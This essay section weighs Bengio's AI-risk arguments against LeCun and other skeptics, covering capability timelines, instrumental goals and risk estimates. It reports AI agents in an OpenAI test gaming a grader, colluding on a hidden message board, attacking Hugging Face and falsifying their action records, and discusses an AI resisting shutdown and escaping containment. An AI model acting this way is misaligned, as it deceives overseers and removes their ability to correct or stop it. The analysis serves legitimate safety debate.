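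Bowman expected language technology to have large effects "over many years or decades", but he didn't claim that AGI was near, and he acknowledged that hype was also real and harmful. His paper weakens the case that human-level AI is far away without showing that it is near. He also proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

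### The evidence at the end of 2026

Probably the best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers give a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

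Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes in March of that year and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached a little over three hours by May 2026. That month METR added a new model to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, presumably because the best models were nearing or had passed that limit.

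In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It put the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months. That pace illustrates Bengio's point about slow governments, because if it continues, time horizons will grow 64-fold in the two years a law might take to pass.

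The doubling time also seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models have also kept improving at mathematics. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of an index of benchmark results kept by the research organization Epoch AI. The gains are uneven, though, and the same model scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

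These systems produce text by predicting the next word, as a skeptic can still point out, but we can infer very little from that about how good the text can be.

Some evidence also bears on Bengio's argument about copied researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But if METR is right, AI began to speed up AI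 research well before it could replace the best researchers, so part of Bengio's loop started earlier than his reply required.

Skeptics also have good evidence, and it passes Bowman's test because it concerns the newest models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, the critic of catastrophe-based regulation mentioned earlier, said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

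In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the broadest case against reading too much into such charts. He compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal research tasks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's reported figure and 41 times Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing.

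Naam's numbers are a strong reason not to expect ASI next year, but they don't justify returning to the old timetable of many decades. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Performance on real work is improving more slowly than that, so the delay is likely to be longer, but progress would have to be far slower to add many decades.

None of this confirms Bengio's interval, which doesn't start until 2028. If superhuman AI arrived next year, his forecast would have been too slow. But it has become very hard to defend the claim that human-level AI is certainly many decades away.

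### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun accepts much of this evidence but thinks the field is taking the wrong approach. At a conference in Paris in July, he said that large language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He favors "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict what their own actions would do to it, and has reportedly raised a billion dollars to build them. He therefore has money at stake in this argument, as do the companies that sell language models.

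In one argument, LeCun compares the amount of data that large models and young children take in. He made it in an interview covered in Chinese by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly the same amount of data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

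The conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation. Much of what a child sees is the same room again and again, while text is full of things that people thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, though they can hear, touch and move around. The argument is also about text alone, and the leading models were no longer text-only by 2024, when Bengio was already writing about their mastery of visual material.

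LeCun's other argument is better. In Seoul in October, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a new task without training. He added that the real world is hard for machines, although language turned out to be easy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The teenager is really an example of how much people can learn from very little experience. That ability matters in an office or a laboratory as well as on the road, so Bengio could not fully answer the argument by replying that his definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

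LeCun attributes the success of language models in programming and mathematics to the predictable sequences in these subjects. A more convincing explanation is that a computer can check the answers, so developers can let a model try many solutions and reinforce the ones that work. This is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. The method is quite close to the AlphaGo half of Bengio's recipe, which also requires a clear way to judge success.

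Bengio and LeCun disagree less about what is missing than their public quarrel suggests. In 2023, Bengio listed a "world model" among the abilities that researchers still had to supply. LeCun thinks it will take a different kind of system, and he may be right, but his argument is about how human-level AI will be built and is little help in predicting when. If his company succeeds, human-level AI could come fairly soon without language models at its center.

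The timeline depends mostly on whether AI research requires the understanding that LeCun says language models lack. If it does, the copies in Bengio's argument will be fast programmers with poor judgment, and people will still have to find the next big idea. METR's failed evaluation designs are consistent with this possibility. If it doesn't, language models could help invent whatever replaces them, and human-level AI could arrive when Bengio expects even if LeCun is right that it requires a different approach.

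### What an early date would prove

Even if AGI arrived in 2028, that would confirm only part of Bengio's argument. METR's horizons measure how hard a task a system can finish, and a mathematics benchmark measures how many problems it can solve, but neither measures what the system would do if people could no longer stop it. Bengio separated ability from goals for the same reason when he defined "superdangerous". LeCun could accept the early date without becoming alarmed because, as Forlini reported, he blames this year's incidents with AI agents on bad design and oversight and calls them "totally preventable".

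Misuse is the exception, because it doesn't require the machine to have strange goals. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and a model that can do hours of skilled work for a company's security team can do similar work for attackers.

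## Replies to the claim that AI will have no harmful goals or can be switched off

A machine that can outplan every human expert becomes dangerous only if it pursues something harmful and people can't stop it. Many skeptics who accept that AGI is coming doubt one of those two conditions.

The best-known doubt is whether AI would have any motive to dominate. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun shared the piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", on Facebook. In the argument that followed, he pointed to orangutans, which are not social animals and don't try to dominate one another. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

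The imagined skeptic in Bengio's FAQ also argues that a superhuman AI would understand our needs and values, so we could simply tell it not to harm us. The skeptic adds that we could write its goals ourselves or build it as a tool with no goals, and that people could decline to build a dangerous system, keep it off the internet or unplug it.

Bengio describes two ways an AI could come to have harmful goals. A person may give it such a goal, or the goal may arise without anyone intending it, either from training or as a step toward some other goal. An objection that refutes one of these accounts often doesn't refute the other.

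### Goals that people supply

When the skeptic asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity, Bengio answers that people have started wars and committed genocide, and that a few such people with access to a superhuman AI would be enough. By June 2023 someone had already given this instruction to an AI agent called Chaos-GPT, as a joke, though the agent was far too incompetent to do any damage. Bengio asks what might happen if someone gave the same instruction in 5 or 10 years.

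Someone could give an AI a harmful goal without wanting a massacre. For example, a government at war could order an AI to win without telling it to put civilian lives above victory. In 2024, Bengio added that a small minority of people who would welcome AI overlords might give an AI a strong survival goal as a gift, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity.

This account doesn't depend on a theory of what machines want, so the remark about horns doesn't refute it. The account also addresses a more philosophical objection in the FAQ, that an AI's goals are inseparable from its intelligence and nobody could replace them with bad ones. Bengio points out that researchers change the goals of learning machines all the time and can train one to do nothing but win at Go.

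But this argument is mostly about misuse, so LeCun could accept all of it and treat the danger as a matter for the police. Misuse would end in catastrophe only if the wrong people got hold of very capable systems and everyone else, including people with well-behaved AIs, failed to stop them.

### Goals that nobody chose

Bengio disputes the idea that an AI that understands us will respect us. He writes that a superhuman AI may not do what we want even if it knows what that is, and he bases this on how developers train chatbots. They use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, and they reward answers that human raters approve of. Raters may approve of an answer because it is true or just because it is convincing, so the training may teach a model to deceive.

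Writing a better objective helps less than one might hope. Bengio cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure of what we care about stops being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it. People also disagree about what they value. He thinks a small error in the objective matters more as the AI grows more powerful than the people who wrote it. In 2024, he added that engineers design only how a system learns, and that what it learns is too complex to check easily for unwanted intentions.

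Instrumental goals can also cause trouble, since an agent may act to keep itself running even though nobody told it to. Bengio also describes "reward tampering", in which a system takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. To keep collecting the reward, it has to keep that control, which amounts to a goal of self-preservation.

None of these arguments assumes that AI would hate people. Bengio borrows Russell's comparison with gorillas, which people are driving toward extinction as a side effect of pursuing profit. Hinton said in September 2026 that our well-being isn't currently the main concern of AI systems. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," Ma quoted him as saying.

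Bengio partly agrees with the skeptic who wants to build AI as a tool. In the FAQ he is "quite confident" that people could build a useful and safe superhuman AI that only answers questions and has no goals. But anyone could then turn it into an agent, as AutoGPT did with ChatGPT, so a safe design would also need a way to stop people from doing this.

### The coffee robot

Bengio had heard LeCun's answer to the argument about instrumental goals four years before he wrote the FAQ. In the 2019 Facebook thread, Russell gave a toy example using a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts to collect rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has a small probability *p* of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

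The robot is certain to deliver the coffee if it presses the button, but delivers it only with probability 1 − *p* if it ignores the button. Pressing is therefore the best choice whenever *p* is above zero, even though Russell gave the robot no fear, ambition or survival instinct.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, this adds a chance *r* that pressing the button ends in failure, so the robot gains by pressing only if *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered that his conclusion followed from the case as he had defined it.

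The example proves that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without any drive to survive or dominate, so LeCun and Zador's remark about horns is true but gives us no reason to think we are safe. Whether a real agent would gain by resisting depends on how strong it is compared with us, and a weak robot does better to leave people alone. Bengio relied on the same condition in 2024, when he argued that deals between two sides hold only while neither can be confident of defeating the other. He doubts that this would be true of humanity and an artificial superintelligence.

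LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world". Once a robot sent to fetch coffee has delivered it, he wrote, the robot has no more reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. He said engineers would build safeguards into the objective from the start, along with a way to add more later, and that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. He compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid.

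Russell replied with the example of Facebook, where LeCun then worked. The company had set its platform to maximize clicks and later dropped that objective. To Russell, this showed that clever people had indeed put the wrong goal into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed a bad effect and corrected it. He suggested that the two sides might agree on a good deal, including that nobody can predict everything a fixed set of incentives will lead to, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that nobody could change.

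Bengio mostly moderated. He thought the question was whether people could handle the gap between a machine's values and their own. He considered this uncertain but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He finished by commenting that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

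The thread ends there, without a reply from LeCun. He had already complained that without even a hint of a design for autonomous AI they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio did not expect such machines soon either, but he thought it was not too early to start working on the problem.

### Brakes with loopholes

Bengio's best answer to the point about brakes came in 2024, though he didn't address it to LeCun. This time he assumes that the developers do include a safeguard, giving the AI a main goal, G, and a safety rule, S, presumably in ordinary language. Nobody can list everything unacceptable completely and exactly, so S is only an approximation and can be read in more than one way.

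If the AI can easily reach its goal G without breaking the instructions S under any interpretation, everything works well. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that does well on both. Bengio expects this search to find plans that satisfy some interpretation of S but not the intended one, much as a company's lawyers find ways to raise profits while respecting the letter of the law.

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent a goal, G, of making sure that a doctor sees every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. The hospital adds a rule, S, that the agent must never turn a patient away or leave anyone without medical attention. On an ordinary day there are enough doctors, and the agent meets the target by scheduling them well. During a flu epidemic, no schedule can meet it. The agent then finds that patients don't count as having arrived while they wait outside in ambulances, so it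 keeps them there with paramedics. It still meets the four-hour target, nobody has been turned away, and everyone has some medical attention, but the patients get sicker and the ambulances can't answer other calls.

The agent in this example has no survival instinct and no wish to harm anyone. It becomes more dangerous as it gets better at its job, because a better search finds more loopholes. Bengio thinks an artificial superintelligence would be better at finding them than the best legal team.

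A skeptic can object that a more intelligent system should also be better at understanding what the hospital meant. That is true, so the vagueness of S can't be the whole problem. The risk depends on how much weight training has given to the intended meaning of S compared with success at G. The argument also assumes that the agent keeps searching. An agent that tells the hospital "I can't do this safely" causes no trouble, and developers can try to train agents to say so.

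LeCun would presumably answer that the hospital will notice the queue of ambulances and rewrite the rule. This is a good answer for most loopholes. Bengio replies that governments keep patching their laws after corporations find the gaps, and that people may not get many attempts with an ASI. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone could still make corrections after the first serious failure. The G and S argument implies that failures are likely when a task is hard, but not that they are irreversible. To show that they are, Bengio also needs to assume a system powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it.

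### Not building it, isolating it, unplugging it

The simplest remedy is not to build a dangerous system, but Bengio gives several reasons why people might do so anyway. They may be greedy or malicious, they may not realize the system is unsafe, or they may knowingly take an enormous risk. His example of such a risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had at least done calculations by which this seemed extremely unlikely, whereas nobody can do a comparable calculation for ASI. In 2024 he added that uncertainty makes wishful thinking easier, because developers can always persuade themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time.

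Bengio accepts that an air gap, which keeps the AI off the network, might help as one of several measures. But the system's operators have to communicate with it, and a persuasive system could influence them. A company also earns more by connecting its AI to as many customers as possible. Even perfect isolation in one laboratory would be useless if somebody stole the model and ran it elsewhere, so everyone, including criminals, would have to follow the same procedures.

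Bengio relies on an overview by Oliver Sourbut to explain why unplugging an AI could be difficult. The AI might gain power too fast for people to react, or without their noticing. It might have copies elsewhere or be able to make new ones. People might also depend on its services so heavily that they would resist turning it off.

This reply is better than the usual one, in which the AI protects itself from being switched off. Most of these difficulties could arise even if the AI had no survival goal, and people could come to depend on it just because it is useful. Hospitals and banks already can't simply switch off their computers. But the reply only lists things that *could* go wrong, and the FAQ doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. A skeptic could fairly answer that engineers might plan for each one.

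### From theory to incidents

When Bengio wrote the FAQ, he had little evidence from real systems on these questions. By the time he announced LawZero in June 2025, he could cite evidence of deception, cheating, lying, hacking and self-preservation in leading models, Fortune (2025) reported. A METR report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included agents fabricating results and trying to hide what they had done.

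The UK's AI Security Institute had similar results. According to an opinion column in Newsday, the institute found in July that every new model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. In another test, with guardrails removed, an Anthropic model lied even though the company had trained it to be honest. The institute concluded that the deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of the model's attempt to finish a difficult task, which is close to what the G and S argument predicts.

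Researchers often have to stage a situation to get a result like this, for example by giving a model access to information that a newer version will replace it. A skeptic can reasonably doubt that such behavior would appear in ordinary use. Nobody staged the events of July 2026, so they are harder to dismiss on that ground.

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent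 six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written.

In Bengio's terms, G was a passing grade, and S was the instruction to attack each program only through one specified weakness. For many tasks, no agent could pass while following the instruction, because the specified weakness did not permit the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

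The agents wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. They believed it would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version did not check this. Most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some of the agents' reasoning closely fits Bengio's account of loopholes. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but when another posted "GO", the first took this as authorization and went ahead. Many others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it without reinterpreting the rule, so Bengio's account was, if anything, too generous. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).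 Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Others refused to take part, and OpenAI found that some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident fits less well with the idea that AI agents will try to preserve themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs. Other agents recruited them by telling them that they had already spoiled their chance of a good score, so they had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others. An instinct for self-preservation would have made this unlikely. If self-preservation is only instrumental, it makes sense, because an agent that can no longer reach its goal has no reason to keep running. LeCun made the same point about the coffee robot in 2019. He found it reassuring, but these agents didn't become harmless when they had nothing left to gain, because they worked on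 one another's goals.

People could still turn the agents off. Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July, and OpenAI began to stop the remaining runs on 19 July. When some of the agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, they waited or told the others. The shutdown was delayed because people didn't know they needed one. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. They fixed part of the problem, which happened to erase the first message board, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

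OpenAI did not discover its own agents' connection to the attack until 20 July. It then paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. The skeptic in the FAQ had said that people would stop when they realized something was unsafe. OpenAI did, but about eight weeks after its own staff saw the first signs.

### Bad containment or bad training

LeCun and Bengio explained the incident differently. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He said they should have been in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Later that month in Seoul, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He had also used aviation as an example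 in the 2019 exchange, remarking that early jetliners had lost their wings.

LeCun has a strong case about the containment. OpenAI admitted that it ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not cover them. If it had, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that, in the same kind of test, the rate at which its model tries to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround ordinary ChatGPT.

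His claim that the agents did what OpenAI asked is weaker. The instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and many of them wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. In 2019 he argued that AI systems carried out what they had learned in training and could not deviate from it on their own, but that premise no longer holds. The agents of July 2026 spent days devising new strategies in the real world, toward goals that nobody had given them.

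Three weeks before LeCun's interview appeared, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the behavior to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of writing by people who were pursuing goals, and themes such as survival and control run through that writing. The company then trains the model by trial and error to reason, to complete tasks with software tools, and to behave in ways that raters approve of. After training, the model acts as if it could still earn rewards. It searches for whatever will achieve its goals, including instrumental ones, and a larger model with longer training searches better. Agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate. Bengio stresses that words like "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

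He offers all this as hypotheses. Part of it has support, though the role of human writing is still a guess. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorized communication between agents also rose, and OpenAI believes it grew out of training them to work in teams. This began before the model took the July tests. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behavior arose in training.

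The two explanations are compatible up to a point, since a leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. They lead to different predictions about how often agents will *try* to break the rules once somebody builds a secure sandbox. Attempts are the useful evidence at that point, because the sandbox would prevent success under either explanation.

A good test would give a series of increasingly capable models the same impossible tasks in a secure sandbox, with clear limits and the option to admit failure. If LeCun is right, nearly all the agents should stop or ask for help, even as the models improve. If Bengio is right, the agents should keep trying to get around the limits, and their attempts should become more frequent or more ingenious as capability and trial-and-error training increase. Bengio predicts that this behavior could become more severe unless companies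 change how they train their most advanced models.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the closest thing to such a test so far, and it supports LeCun's view because it shows how much depends on the setup. But if the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven would have remained, and in July hundreds of agents joined in after a single agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. OpenAI also published the figure for only one kind of test and not for successive models. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

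For a falling number of attempts to support LeCun, the people counting them would also need records that the agents could not alter. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people, but altered records could still make the count wrong.

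## Replies to the claim that the risk is too improbable or too uncertain to act on

A skeptic can accept that an AI system might form harmful goals and escape correction, but still think the whole chain of events is too unlikely to plan for. Another may object that nobody has any idea how likely it is. The imagined skeptic in Bengio's FAQ raises both objections, arguing that distant risks nobody can model clearly should count for much less in our decisions, and that extinction is so uncertain that we can basically ignore it.

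Calling the risk too improbable requires a low probability estimate, which doesn't fit well with the objection that nobody has an estimate. Bengio answered the improbability objection with a formula in 2023 and a survey result in 2024. He has more trouble with the uncertainty objection and concedes part of it.

### Four statements and a formula

The poll at the start of the FAQ has four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

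- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** If A is true, someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses will still protect us from catastrophe.

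Readers give each statement a probability and combine the four:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is one minus the chance that neither does. The last factor is the chance that our defenses fail.

Suppose a reader puts A at 50%, B at 20%, C at 30% and D at 80%. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the chance of at least one is 0.44. The risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4%. If the same reader trusts our defenses more and raises D to 99%, the risk drops to 0.22%. To get an equal drop by doubting that superhuman AI is coming, the reader would have to lower A from 50% to 2.5%.

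A skeptic can accept nearly everything Bengio writes about timing and human malice and still estimate a low risk of catastrophe by trusting our defenses. LeCun makes a similar argument when he says that each person's AI assistant will filter out manipulation by other AIs.

Bengio says less about D than about the other statements. He points out that society developed its protections against crime to deal with human beings, and that they might not hold against a stronger intelligence. Engineers likewise designed cyber defenses to stop one carefully written attack at a time, but an AI could launch many different ones at once.

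A value of 99% for D is also harder to justify than it may seem, because the defenses have to stop every attempt. If 100 people each make one independent attempt, and the defenses have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping them all is only 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt.

The skeptic can reply that attacks come one after another and defenders learn from the early ones. Bengio's wording excludes such learning, since D concerns *existing* defenses in a society that doesn't change. He says the formula describes a status quo in which people fail to take the danger seriously in time. It is a warning about what could happen if nobody reacted, though people usually do.

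The formula also treats B and C as independent, meaning that the chance of one is the same whether or not the other happens. They probably aren't independent, because cheap and poorly protected systems would make both more likely, but this hardly changes the result. With B at 20% and C at 30%, the chance of at least one is 30% if B never happens without C, and 50% if the two never happen together. The final risk in the example is therefore between 3% and 5%, however B and C are related. The choice of 20% for B matters more, and it is probably too low, given that someone had already, as a joke, told an AI agent to destroy humanity. If B is certain, C no longer affects the result and the risk rises to 10%.

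Statement A causes a bigger problem, because the formula assigns no risk if superhuman AI arrives after 2033 or if only the richest companies can afford it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio writes that he is most concerned about a sudden jump in intelligence from combining a better algorithm with massive computing resources. He writes that the first people to run such a system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". The poll leaves out the case in which only a giant company could afford that first system, so a low result shouldn't reassure anyone who shares his concern.

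Bengio adds in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is right if every user independently has the same small chance of causing B or C. In the example, the risk would fall about 760-fold, from 4.4% to less than 0.01%. But restricting access would help much less with a flaw that all copies of a system share. If a developer's training method produces misaligned agents, a thousand users could be about as likely to run into the problem as a million.

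### Averaging people who disagree

Bengio tells readers who are unsure of the four probabilities to average the *product* over the possible values, which they could get by polling experts. Averaging each factor before multiplying can give a very different result. Suppose half of the respondents put the formula's three factors at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the other half put them at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The worried half arrives at a risk of about 40% and the unworried half at 0.01%, so the average is about 20%. Averaging each factor first gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.255, which multiply to only about 6%. This result is too low because it combines the optimists' answer to one question with the pessimists' answer to the next, even though the same people are worried about all three.

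Researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from Yampolskiy, 20% from Bengio and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Averaging Bengio's and LeCun's figures gives about 10%, an estimate that neither of them holds.

It can be reasonable to act on a probability that nobody believes, such as one between two experts' estimates. If two equally good engineers inspect a bridge, and one gives it a 40% chance of collapsing while the other sees almost no danger, a sensible mayor closes the bridge. This is also the best answer to the skeptic who wants to ignore uncertain risks, because someone who can't tell whether a risk is 40% or 0.01% shouldn't treat it as 0.01%.

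However, averaging gives the worried half nearly all the influence. If the unworried half lowered its estimate from 0.01% to zero, the average would still be about 20%. Skeptics who already think a risk is very small can lower the average much only by adding more skeptics to the poll, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to relying on the average at all. When people multiply several conditional probabilities, each uncertain by orders of magnitude, a few very bad combinations can pull the average far above the typical result. Bates estimates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The typical result may better describe the world we probably live in, but people also have to prepare for unlikely worlds that are much worse, and Bengio is right to average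 for that purpose.

### Pascal's wager and the 5% figure

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if you doubt that God exists, because disbelief risks an infinite loss. Many people distrust this argument because it would work for any large enough threat, however absurd. Some skeptics think warnings about AI have the same fault. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs everything else.

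Bengio replied in 2024 that the probabilities aren't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a recent survey had given a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He added that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, since many outcomes short of extinction would also be unacceptable. He considered this an ordinary decision under risk, like many that governments face.

This is a good reply to the charge as skeptics usually make it. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5%. But elsewhere in the essay, Bengio doesn't rely on the probability being that high. He writes that the stakes would warrant our attention even if the event were unlikely, and that extinction risks deserve special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". A government that kept spending until the risk was infinitesimal might never stop, which is why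 people are suspicious of Pascalian arguments.

The 5% is the median estimate of Bengio's colleagues, not his own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. By citing the median, he chose a lower number that skeptics would find harder to attribute to him personally.

He dated the survey to December 2023, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they ran it in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and offered most of them $50. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Bengio was one of the respondents.

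Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all also answered a fourth question, about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
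| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second row is strange because the median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and presumably mentioning a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine.

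Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but thought it would take until 2116 for machines to fully automate every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The lower answers came from people who had first read examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning.

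If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their answer of 5% could reflect almost any real estimate. Katja Grace, who led the survey, doubts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents also gave a probability of at least 10%.

Bengio's use of the median also conflicts with his 2023 advice to average, and he doesn't explain the switch. The averages for the three extinction questions run from 14% to 19%. The median is safer to use against skeptics because a few answers of 90% can't raise it, but the same survey supports a risk of 5% or 16% depending on whether a writer uses the median or the average.

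### Who answered, and how much they knew

The response rate was 15%, so worried people might have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts answers this fairly convincingly. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

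This makes it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the result. It doesn't rule out every difference between the people who replied and the 85% who didn't, but correcting for some of the known differences would raise the estimate. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

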